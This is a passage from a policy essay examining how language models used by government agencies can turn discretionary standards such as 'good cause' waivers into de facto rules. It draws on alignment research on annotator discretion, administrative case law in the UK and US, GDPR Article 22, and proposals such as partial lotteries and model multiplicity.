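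Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude "alignment discretion" in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They compare annotators with judges, who also have to apply abstract principles to situations nobody anticipated. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that a rule either applies or doesn't, while principles have weight and someone has to balance them.

Annotators also lack the checks that judges face. Legal precedents develop slowly, one case at a time, so other courts can review and correct them. The effects of annotators' choices can reach millions of conversations as soon as a developer releases a model, and annotators who only pick between two answers leave no reasons for anyone to review. Buyl and colleagues say the process resembles a "kangaroo court".

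To measure this discretion, they used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm". For each principle, they asked GPT-4o which of two answers followed it better, or whether neither clearly did. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other answer.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each answer.
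- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Buyl and colleagues sorted two public collections of human comparisons in this way, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of the pairs, so the annotator had to decide which to follow. When the principles were indifferent, the annotator had no guidance from them. Better drafting can't easily remove this discretion. More specific principles would conflict less often but leave more pairs without guidance. Adding principles to cover those pairs would probably create more conflicts.

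A consensus leaves the annotator nothing to decide, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against it arbitrary. They calculate an annotator's arbitrariness as a share of the consensus pairs on which the annotator had a preference:

arbitrariness = choices against the consensus ÷ all choices where there was a consensus

Human annotators went against the consensus in 28.9% of these pairs in Anthropic's collection and 14.4% in the other.

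"Arbitrary" may be too harsh a word, because the figures partly measure disagreement with GPT-4o. The annotators hadn't worked from these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was harmful. An annotator who went against the consensus may have been careless, or may have cared about something that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o's arbitrariness was below 1% in both collections, but it was also the reference judge, so its score mainly shows that it agreed with itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't the reference judge, scored 9.3% and 6.9%.

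For conflicts, Buyl and colleagues measure what they call principle supremacy. The supremacy of one principle over another is the share of conflicts between the two in which the annotator sides with the first:

supremacy of *c* over *c′* = conflicts won by *c* ÷ all conflicts between *c* and *c′*

One conversation in Anthropic's collection shows how wins are counted. A user asked how to convince a friend to become an atheist. One answer asked how the user wanted to persuade the friend, and GPT-4o judged it more helpful and more obedient. The other asked what the user understood about how belief in God could be good for the friend, and GPT-4o judged it more balanced and better at avoiding harm. The human annotator chose the second answer, which counts as four wins because balance and avoiding harm each beat both helpfulness and obedience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose the second answer, while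 DeepSeek-V3 chose the first.

From all these wins, Buyl and colleagues give each principle a score, much as chess players get ratings. The gap between two principles' scores predicts how often one will beat the other:

predicted share of wins for *c* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* − *w′*))

Here *w* and *w′* are the scores of *c* and *c′*. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 0.85 predicts that the higher principle wins about 70% of the time. In Anthropic's collection, no principle won every conflict, but the human annotators put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty near the top. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm.

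Someone could use the same method to find out how annotators balance sympathy for illness against personal responsibility. They would have to write down those two principles and get access to the developer's data, which most developers keep private.

Developers also choose the annotators. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI once selected them partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers. When a model compares answers instead, the balance between principles can depend on chance. In an earlier version of Anthropic's method, the model drew one principle at random from a list for each comparison. One comparison might use a principle about compassion and the next a principle about responsibility, without anyone having decided which should prevail.

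### What training does with the choices

Annotators can compare only a limited number of answers, so developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answer an annotator would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Either step can fail to preserve the annotators' priorities.

Buyl and colleagues tested this by ranking the 21 principles by priority for each annotator and each model. They then measured how far two rankings differed, from 0% for identical rankings to 100% for reversed ones, with unrelated rankings at about 50%. On Anthropic's collection, two reward models that the researchers trained on the human choices differed from the human ranking by 14% and 21%. But the language models they trained with those reward models differed from it by 71% and 44%. Before that training, the language models had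 differed by 69% and 39%, so the training brought neither closer to the annotators.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for current models. The researchers trained two small models and tested them by asking which of two answers was better, instead of examining answers the models wrote. A model might learn to write what annotators like and still be poor at comparing answers. One model went against the consensus in about two-thirds of cases, which is worse than chance and suggests that it handled the comparisons badly.

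Even so, an agency can't safely infer a model's priorities from the developer's documents or data. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but nobody enters a number for how much illness should count against lateness, so someone has to test the finished model to find it.

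### One sentence in the prompt

The prompt is the agency's first chance to influence the choice directly. An official might write, "Consider whether the applicant has missed earlier deadlines." This instruction makes the woman's record relevant but leaves open how much it should count, and even in which direction, so the model's training determines both.

The official could find out how the model applies the sentence by giving it copies of the woman's file that differ only in the number of earlier missed deadlines and the length of her hospital stay. Suppose the model excuses someone with a clean record after three days in hospital, and requires three more days for each earlier missed deadline. The woman has missed three, so she would need twelve days in hospital. She spent seven, so the model refuses her.

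Nobody at the agency chose that exchange rate, but once officials have seen it, leaving it alone is a choice. They could tell the model to ignore earlier lateness caused by the same illness, and the woman would then qualify easily. They would need to repeat the test after every later edit, because Liao and colleagues found that surrounding instructions can make a model apply a rule more leniently.

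The people who make this choice may not realise they are making one. A senior official who would insist on approving a new regulation might let a technician write the prompt. Applicants would see only the letter that grants or refuses their request.

### Where to draw the line

A model can also report a probability, for example that the woman's file is 40% likely to show good cause. Someone then has to choose a cut-off above which the agency grants a waiver. Casey and Niblett argue in *Problems with Probability* that even a cut-off of 50%, which may look neutral, can change the law.

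They distinguish predictions about facts from predictions about legal outcomes. The woman was either in hospital or not, and a court that acts on the more probable answer will make the fewest mistakes. It is like guessing the colour of balls drawn from an urn with 80 black and 20 white. Someone who always guesses black is right 80 times in 100, and would do worse by sometimes guessing white.

A predicted legal outcome has no such fact behind it. Casey and Niblett give the example of a delivery driver who may be an employee or an independent contractor. Canadian courts decide which by looking at the whole relationship between driver and company. If an algorithm predicts an 80% chance that a driver would be found an employee, courts would treat 80 of 100 such drivers as employees. But if judges turn every prediction above 50% into a "yes", all 100 become employees. Casey and Niblett describe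 this as turning adjudication after the event into rule-making before it.

The change is greatest near the cut-off. Today, someone with a 49% chance of winning $1 million and someone with a 51% chance would both settle for around $500,000. With a cut-off of 50%, the first claim would be worth nothing and the second the full $1 million. Different algorithms can give different probabilities for the same facts, so lawyers would start to argue over which algorithm the court should use.

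Casey and Niblett also find drawbacks in the alternatives. A court could award 80% of the damages, but then a defendant with a 2% chance of losing would always have to pay something. It could hold 80 of every 100 defendants liable at random, but that would treat identical people differently. Or it could use the algorithm only for easy cases, such as those with a chance of liability below 5% or above 95%, and leave the rest to judges. Someone would still have to choose those limits, and widening them to save time would bring back the original problem.

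Where a waiver request does have a right answer, the best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant has good cause, *R* the harm of refusing someone who has it, and *G* the harm of granting a waiver to someone who doesn't. Granting the waiver does less expected harm when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means when:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *R*)

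If refusing a deserving applicant is as bad as granting an undeserved waiver, the cut-off is 50% and the woman loses. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20% and she wins. An agency that uses 50% therefore treats the loss of a sick woman's benefit as no worse than an undeserved waiver.

Officials can make this choice without noticing it. If they ask the model to answer only "grant" or "refuse", and the software picks the more probable word, they have in effect adopted a cut-off of 50%. They do the same if they follow the majority of 21 runs, which means a waiver requires at least eleven "grant" answers. An applicant with a 30% chance of a "grant" on each run would rarely get that many, but if five were enough, she would get a waiver about 80% of the time. A programmer could set either number without changing the statute or the prompt.

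### Buying the next version

When the agency buys a new model, every choice described so far is open again. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that government agencies often make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, but treat the decision as an ordinary purchase. Purchasing procedures aren't designed for the public debate and reasoned explanation that people expect of policymaking. A supplier's engineers can therefore end up making choices that a legislature left to the agency. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to recognise which design choices are policy and to deliberate about them openly.

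The agency's buyers could easily miss a change in how the model treats the woman. Suppose they test the old and new versions on 1,000 past files for which senior staff have agreed on the right answers. Ten of the files involve chronic illness and repeated lateness, and all ten applicants deserved a waiver. The old version grants all ten and the new one refuses them all, which lowers its score by one percentage point. If the new version also corrects 20 mistakes in other files, its overall score still rises by a point, so it looks like an improvement. At the same rate, it would wrongly refuse waivers to about 10,000 people in a year with a million requests.

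A new version may also reflect principles that the developer has revised. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A model trained on the new text might respond differently to an applicant who says she was in hospital but encloses no proof. OpenAI announced the update publicly, but someone at the agency would have to realise that it could affect decisions about late paperwork.

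The published principles may not cover the model an agency wants to buy. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Anthropic's general-access models, and they say that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Before buying a specialised model, an agency would have to ask which principles, if any, the developer had used.

### When the model chooses a policy

A model can also make a general choice while deciding a single case. In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic notes that the choices of a model's copies are highly correlated, so consistent mistakes compound. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them. This advice mainly concerns requests that some people could misuse. Claude should refuse some of these even if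 only one sender in a million would use the answer to cause harm, but it can help with others even if most senders intend harm, because they could do little damage.

Suppose the agency's model reasons about the woman's letter as follows. Each year 1,000 people send similar letters, without proof, describing a recurring illness, a week in hospital and three earlier missed deadlines. If 700 are telling the truth, and wrongly granting a waiver is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the best single policy is to grant all 1,000 waivers. If only 400 are telling the truth, the best policy is to refuse all 1,000, including the 400 honest applicants.

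The model is close to making a rule when it picks one answer for a whole class of people by considering the effects on the class. An honest applicant can be refused because of what other people might write, just as a minimum driving age stops a careful fifteen-year-old from driving.

Schauer would still not call the policy a rule if the model reconsiders when the facts change. A letter from the woman's consultant would put her in a smaller class, in which nearly everyone is telling the truth, and the best policy for that class is to grant the waiver. With enough evidence, she would be the only person in her class, and choosing a policy for it would be the same as judging her case.

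However, only facts that are hard to fake can shrink the class. She could add that she missed her sister's wedding because of the flare-up, but a dishonest applicant could type the same sentence. The model has reason to discount any detail that is easy to invent, so its policy will be most like a rule for applicants who can't document what makes their case different, including some who have no regular doctor to write them a letter.

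Human officers also discount stories that anyone could tell. But when one policy covers a million files, advisers have more reason to learn which undocumented stories succeed, and more people will use those stories. The share of honest letters then falls, and granting every such request may no longer be the best policy.

The agency could make this choice itself instead of leaving it to the model. An official could write in the prompt that the model should accept an applicant's account of an illness unless something in the file contradicts it. That instruction would be a rule, and it would lead the model to accept some false accounts, but a named official would have chosen it and could explain why.

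## What does the law say when software fixes a discretion?

An official who writes a rule into the model's prompt decides in advance what the legislature left open. English courts would ask whether the agency still listens to applicants who have something new to say. US courts would ask whether the agency let the public comment before it treated the rule as binding. Judges developed both tests for officials who followed a policy or formula that somebody had chosen, but a language model may follow a policy that nobody chose.

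### Twenty-pound cylinders

In English law, a public body fetters its discretion when it binds itself in advance so tightly that it no longer considers individual cases. This is unlawful, but the body may still have a policy and usually follow it. The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

A 1966 Act gave the Board of Trade discretion to make grants towards new industrial plant, normally 20% of the cost. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, so a grant at the normal rate would have been worth at least £800,000. But the Board had a rule against funding items costing less than £25.

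British Oxygen relied on a 1919 judgment by Lord Justice Bankes. He had distinguished between a tribunal that hears an applicant and then follows its policy unless the case is exceptional, and one that refuses to hear a whole class of applications. Lord Reid agreed that officials must not refuse to listen, but he saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He said a ministry that had handled many similar applications would almost certainly have "a policy so precise that it could well be called a rule". He had no objection to this as long as the ministry would always listen to anyone with something new to say, which it could do by reading letters. The Board's officials had carefully considered everything British Oxygen sent them, so the company lost on this point.

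Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning. He thought it rather pointless to make officials consider applications that were bound to fail under their own policy, although applicants could still argue for a different policy.

The ruling gives officials less freedom under a standard like "good cause" than the minister had under the 1966 Act. That Act offered no guidance on which eligible firms should get a grant, so Lord Reid found nothing to stop the minister from adopting a limiting rule in good faith. He added that officials must follow any policy an Act does indicate. A waiver for "good cause" indicates a policy, so an agency that refused every work-related excuse might be misreading its statute, even if it read the paramedic's letter carefully.

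Lord Reid's busy ministry is much like an agency that receives a million requests a year. The imagined model that weighs every detail would probably satisfy the first part of his test, because a new fact can change its answer. The strict model reads the paramedic's letter but can hardly be said to listen, because it would refuse her whatever the letter said about the flood.

He also thought officials should sometimes hear a substantial argument for changing the policy itself. Neither model can do this alone. Suppose an applicant persuades the weighing model that shift workers deserve more leniency. Her argument affects only her own request, because the weights stay the same. The agency would also need a person who reads such arguments and has the power to change the prompt.

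### A formula for steel waste

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before the rule can bind anyone. General statements of policy are exempt. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, illustrates the difference with petrol pumps. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive trade practices. If it issues guidance that a pump without an octane rating is deceptive, it still has to prove deception each time it takes a station to court. If it makes a binding rule after public comment, it only has to prove that the rating was missing, and the station's owner can no longer argue that no customer was misled.

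An agency can also use a computer program to take away arguments like this. In *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (1988), a steelmaker asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take the sludge from its Michigan plant off a list of hazardous wastes. The EPA used a program that estimated how toxic substances would spread through groundwater to a well, based on reasonable worst-case assumptions rather than the conditions at a particular site. The program predicted significant contamination with lead and cadmium, and the EPA refused the request.

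The EPA told the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the program was a non-binding policy and only "one of many tools". The court gave this little weight and looked at what the EPA had done. Of about 100 final decisions, the agency could point to only four in which it had rejected the program's predictions. In three it had corrected faulty data, and in the fourth it had approved the waste on condition that the company test every batch with the same program. Judge Williams reasoned that an agency with a rule "If A, then B" doesn't show an open mind by accepting that A is false. The EPA had also told another steelmaker that it would not consider criticisms of the program.

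The court held that the program was a rule, even though it covered only six of the eleven factors the EPA had to consider. The agency had invited comments on the program, but the summary of the notice mentioned only six companies' petitions. Judge Williams called this a "crabwise" way to introduce a rule and sent the case back.

He did not find the program inaccurate, and he let the EPA keep it as a non-binding policy if the agency stayed open in every case to challenges to the program itself, as well as to how it had applied the program. The EPA could instead adopt the program as a regulation through the required procedure, and then it would not have to defend the program in each case. The disability grid survived in the Supreme Court partly because the government had adopted it as a regulation. A US agency that follows the procedure can therefore settle a question that an English authority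 relying only on its own policy would have to keep open.

### Care hours in Arkansas

For about seventeen years, nurses at the Arkansas Department of Human Services decided how much paid help disabled people needed at home with washing, eating and taking medicine. A judgment published by the Arkansas Judiciary records that they used their professional discretion and awarded the people in the case up to 56 hours a week. In 2016 the department replaced this discretion with an algorithm that put each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours.

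Several of them sued, alleging an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would leave someone on 56 hours with about 32. They described going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatment, according to a digest of the case by midpage (2017).

In November 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the cuts. It found that the plaintiffs were likely to win because the department hadn't said in its public notice that it was adopting the new method. The court wasn't persuaded by the department's argument that beneficiaries knew about the method anyway. It didn't decide whether the algorithm measured people's needs well.

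The department then lost at trial. On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules allowing this. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule and that a legislative body approved it the same week. Griffen held the department in contempt for continuing to use the algorithm, but the state's supreme court reversed him by five votes to two, the newspaper also reported. The department later adopted a new rule with proper notice, and the trial court lifted its ban. The supreme court therefore dismissed the department's appeal as moot in 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

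The plaintiffs had a right to notice, which gave them more time. The rulings didn't rest on any right to a nurse's judgement, so an agency that announced its algorithm clearly and considered the comments could have avoided this challenge.

The case also shows that a discretion can be hard to restore. After Griffen's ruling, officials said that his orders and federal guidance together left them no way to enrol new people or reassess the 8,800 already in the programme. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a backlog of 870 applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments.

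### A tool that stopped recommending release

US immigration officers can choose whether to detain or release some of the people they arrest while their cases continue. Regulations allow release if a person shows that he is not dangerous and will probably attend hearings. From 2013, officers used a risk-assessment tool that could recommend release, release on bond (a payment the person forfeits by not appearing), detention, or referral to a supervisor. According to the complaint in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in 2017, which left detention as the only outcome the tool could recommend.

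The plaintiffs alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted an unannounced policy of detaining almost everyone. Their evidence came from ICE data, which civil liberties lawyers had obtained in a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

| ICE's New York office | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests: released without bond | 16% | under 2% |
| All arrests: offered bond | 13% | under 0.1% |
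| People the tool rated low-risk: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

ICE answered that the decision was "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel" because a supervisor made the final decision in each case after using the tool. It pointed out that the tool increasingly referred cases to supervisors, that officers were departing from its recommendations more often, and that most of the people arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that none of this explained the abrupt change in 2017. He did not require a written policy, because a court could infer one from what the agency did. He wrote that ICE could not credibly dispute what "its own data strongly shows".

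His ruling was preliminary, so he decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. He didn't have to decide whether a blanket policy was lawful, because ICE had not defended one, but he said that such a policy was inconsistent with the statute and regulations, at least without notice and comment. He ordered the office not to apply stricter practices than it had before June 6, 2017, but he didn't order anyone's release. He also refused to make officers consider disability, as the plaintiffs had asked, partly because the plaintiffs had no data showing that officers ignored it.

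Winning in court did not reliably change what officers did. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports the plaintiffs' claim that ICE kept using the tool after the order. A 2022 settlement required individual decisions. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged in March 2025 that the office had released one person and offered nobody bond between January 2024 and February 2025.

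*Velesaca* is weak evidence that officers defer to software, because they were already detaining 53% of low-risk people without bond when the tool could still recommend release. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* argues from ICE's records that officers manipulated the tool to support blanket detention, which would mean that officials chose the outcome and then changed the software to match it. The case is still useful field evidence about human sign-off. Whether officers deferred to the tool or manipulated it, a supervisor's final say on each case did little to show that anyone had seriously considered release.

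### Could a court find a language model's rule?

The court in *McLouth* treated a computer program as a rule, and the court in *Velesaca* inferred a policy from outcomes without a document that stated it. An applicant refused by an agency's model might cite both cases to argue that the model's pattern of decisions is a rule that needed public comment. Neither case involved a language model, and the argument would be harder to prove if the agency used one.

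McLouth's engineers could criticise the EPA's program because they could read its assumptions. The lawyers in *Velesaca* didn't need to read the tool, because detention rates close to 100% stood out. The weighing model has neither readable assumptions nor a conspicuous overall refusal rate. Suppose it refuses 40% of requests overall but 98% of the 5,000 that involve a grandparent's death. Treating those 5,000 like the others would lower the overall refusal rate by less than a third of a percentage point. To a judge who saw only the totals, the decisions would look like individual judgement. The applicants' lawyers would have to guess that a grandparent's death mattered and then get the records sorted by that reason. The strict model's refusals of work excuses would be easier to find, since many agencies record the reason an applicant gives.

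A court might also hesitate to call the grandparent pattern a rule because no official adopted it. The judge could treat the roughly 4,900 refusals as separate decisions, some of them mistaken, and tell each applicant to appeal. In reply, applicants could cite *McLouth*, where the court asked whether the agency was open to argument and gave little weight to the agency's label for its program. If officials approve nearly everything the model recommends and won't hear criticism of how it weighs grief, they are treating its answers much as the EPA treated its program's predictions.

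The agency would then have to decide what to publish for comment. It could publish the prompt, but the prompt may not cover grandparents. It could also publish the model's answers to several hundred sample requests, which would let charities and lawyers object to particular results. Any change of model might then count as an amendment and need another round of comments. Notice and comment works better when software changes every few years than when it changes every few months.

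Bell doubts that courts would accept a regulation based on a link that nobody can explain, even if it predicted well. He compares rules to algorithms because a lawmaker also links a trait to a harm. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, grounded airline pilots at sixty to reduce the risk of heart attacks in flight. That link is rough, but anyone can understand it. Machine learning can find inexplicable ones, such as a link between the fruit people buy for breakfast and the shoes they prefer. If Bell is right, an agency that defended its model's pattern as a proper rule might have to explain why each influential feature matters, which it often couldn't do.

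### When does a person count as the decider?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software produces.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases.

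The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't taken. Scoring is still allowed under Article 22's exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The ruling also leaves national courts to judge how much reliance counts as drawing strongly.

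If an EU agency's officers followed the model in almost every case, Article 22 would probably still apply to the agency's decisions, even though officers signed them. Applicants could then be entitled to safeguards, such as human review of a refusal. This protection is narrower than the rule against fettering, because a reviewer could satisfy Article 22 by reading the paramedic's file and then applying a fixed ban on work excuses.

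The UK has since loosened the EU's restriction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations take most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, so they would cover many waiver requests from people who were ill. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so an official's signature alone is not enough. But that phrase is itself a standard, and regulators and courts will have to decide how much thought an official must give to a decision to meet it.

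### Advice that makes one answer look inevitable

An officer who reads the whole file and thinks about it carefully may still lose some of her discretion. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, calls this "discretion flattening" in *The art of judging in the era of AI* (2026). She describes AI that makes no mistakes. It finds the right law, summarises the facts accurately and recommends a result that the law permits, but its analysis may be so coherent that the judge overlooks other permissible results.

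Schwartz thinks this can happen in two ways. A judge may fail to notice that the law leaves her a choice. Or she may know she has a choice but consider fewer options because she starts from the AI's framing. When a standard tells judges to balance several factors, no formula gives the correct weights, so in Schwartz's view an AI that has already balanced them has done the judge's work.

In the car-crash experiment, federal judges split almost evenly under South Dakota's standard, while GPT-5 always took the same side. A judge who read one of GPT-5's opinions first might have concluded that the shared home decided the question, though the standard may permit either answer.

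Lawyers could object that this is an old problem. Judges have long relied on bench memos, in which a clerk summarises a case and often recommends a result, and a forceful brief can also make one outcome look inevitable. Schwartz answers that people give machines a special authority. She cites experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, published in 2019, in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

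She also draws on newer work by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, who use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer uncritically. Schwartz recounts that in their three experiments, access to AI substantially improved people's performance when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. That would weaken the obvious safeguard of letting officials accept the model's advice when they feel sure and ask a colleague when they don't.

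These experiments support Schwartz only indirectly. Shaw and Nave could count mistakes because their tasks had right answers, whereas discretion flattening concerns cases with several acceptable answers. Schwartz accepts that flattening differs from cognitive surrender and argues only that surrender may make it worse. A direct test would give judges a case with two lawful outcomes. Some judges would read a good AI analysis favouring one outcome, others would read an equally good AI analysis favouring the other, and both groups would be compared with judges who had no analysis. The test would also need a group who read the same analysis under a clerk's name, to check Schwartz's answer about bench memos.

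Her answer may also depend on how people feel about AI at the time. Judges who have read about citations invented by AI might trust a machine less than they trust a clerk. Schwartz expects that caution to fade as the tools improve, since excellent work gives a judge less reason to be suspicious.

A better answer to the objection doesn't depend on whether people trust machines more than clerks. Different clerks push judges in different directions, while one model pushes them all the same way. Return to the 10,000 people whose letters went to an old address, whose story 600 of the 1,000 officers would accept. Let *d* be the share of decisions in which an officer simply adopts the advice in front of her. If the model always recommends refusal, the number of waivers is:

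10,000 × 0.6 × (1 − *d*)

If officers never defer to the model, they grant 6,000 waivers. If they defer half the time, they grant 3,000, and if they defer nine times in ten, they grant 600. If 1,000 clerks wrote the advice instead, and divided 60 to 40 as the officers do, the officers would grant about 6,000 waivers however much they deferred. Deference would only change which applicants won. Deference to one model turns its disposition into something close to a rule, even though an officer still signs every refusal.

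Formal guarantees of human control don't stop software from fixing a discretion. India's proposed regulations for AI in courts, which Schwartz discusses, put "human primacy and judicial independence" at their centre and allow AI only to assist judges. Schwartz argues that a judge can make the final decision and still let the AI define the choice. A judge's signature doesn't show whether she recognised how much discretion the law gave her. Schwartz says most judges don't yet use AI extensively to decide cases, so the problem may be more pressing in government offices, where one official may sign hundreds of decisions a week.

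An agency could tell its officers to depart from the model whenever they disagree with it. Bell points out that an officer can't easily tell when to depart from it without knowing how much weight the algorithm gave each factor. He also sees reason to think that letting people override an algorithm produces no better results than following it. If officers override it on instinct, applicants with the same story will again get different answers depending on who reads their files, which is the problem the agency bought the model to solve.

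## How could case-by-case judgement be kept?

An agency that wants individual judgement can decide close cases at random, combine several models, send some cases to people, hear appeals, or publish how the model tends to decide so that the public can challenge it. These options are more deliberate than letting officers override the model on instinct, but some of them only spread mistakes more evenly, without giving anyone's circumstances more thought.

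Suppose the model estimates the probability that each applicant has good cause, and the agency grants a waiver when that probability is above 50%. The model is confident about 900,000 of the year's million requests. The other 100,000 are close, with probabilities spread evenly between 30% and 70%. If those probabilities are accurate, the cut-off gives the wrong answer on about 40,000 of them. Suppose the confident decisions contain another 10,000 errors, including 4,900 refusals of people who lost a grandparent, bringing the total to 50,000, as in the earlier examples.

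### Leaving close cases to chance

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on Broome's idea that people with unequal claims should have unequal chances. They accept that it would be very unfair if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won a kidney ahead of one with a 99% chance, so they also propose a partial lottery. The strongest claims succeed, the weakest fail, and a weighted draw decides among the rest.

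One study used Swiss unemployment records from 2003 to test the effect of allocating some places by lottery. It imagined a programme with places for a quarter of the people, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When the programme took the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those chosen were in that target group. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

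Another version used 11 models, each trained on a different random half of the data. Anyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter got a place, and the rest entered a draw weighted by how many models had put them there. With one type of model, this left 32% of the places to chance and made the results only 0.2 points worse.

Several research funders already use partial lotteries, usually giving everyone in the middle group the same chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) shows that in such designs, changing one review score by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. The paper uses review scores from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. It proposes that an applicant's chance should rise in a straight line with their score, from 0% to 100%. The funder moves the whole line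 up or down until the chances add up to the number of awards. With two awards and four candidates, for example, the chances might be 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

Waivers have no fixed number, so the agency could simply choose where the line starts and ends. For a file with a probability *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, it might set:

chance of a waiver = (*p* − 0.3) / 0.4

Under the lottery, the woman with Crohn's disease, whose file has a probability of 40%, would have a 25% chance of a waiver instead of a certain refusal. Moving from a probability of 49% to 51% would raise the chance of a waiver from 47.5% to 52.5%, whereas under the cut-off it turns a refusal into a waiver.

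However, the lottery sometimes picks the less probable answer, so errors on the close files rise from 40,000 to about 43,300. Two applicants with identical close files would also get opposite results about a third of the time.

A lottery gives both applicants the same chance and avoids a sharp cut-off between people who are almost identical, but those advantages justify it only for scarce goods, and waivers aren't scarce. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because a court must judge each defendant separately, not in comparison with others. The same reason applies to "good cause". Their lottery would suit the regional offices' emergency grants, where there isn't enough money for everyone who deserves it.

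A lottery near the margin also does not help the bereaved applicants. If the model gives their requests a probability of 5%, those requests never enter the draw.

### Using several models

Developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. An applicant refused by one model can fairly ask why the agency didn't use another. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) discusses three ways to respond. The agency could follow the majority of the models, pick a model at random for each case, or pick one model at random and use it for everyone.

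Suppose 10,000 people tell the story about an old address, and 60% of the available models would accept it. A majority vote of the models grants all 10,000 waivers. Drawing a model at random for each file grants about 6,000. Drawing one model at the start of the year and using it for every file has a 60% chance of granting them all and a 40% chance of granting none.

Black and colleagues think a majority vote suits governments, which have a special legal duty to be consistent. For private employers and lenders, they see a case for each firm drawing its own model, so that a person one firm rejects may succeed at another. A majority vote makes an agency's decisions depend less on chance in how any one model was trained. But the voting models still produce a single pattern of decisions, so the agency still has a de facto rule, though a steadier one.

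Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm built from many can match the accuracy of separate algorithms by copying their decisions, and can exceed it by pooling their information. In their simulations, each firm's estimate of a candidate was off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 25 such estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. The combined algorithm chose the best candidates, separate firms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse.

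They doubt that anyone would build the combined algorithm. If one firm gives candidates a personality test and another studies their social media, the algorithm needs both kinds of data, although each may add little to the other. In a market, a rival can profit by finding good candidates the shared algorithm overlooks. The agency has no rivals, so it would have to pay for the extra information itself. Pooling also works less well when the estimates share errors. With the correlation of 0.56 measured among three leading models, averaging 25 estimates would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.38.

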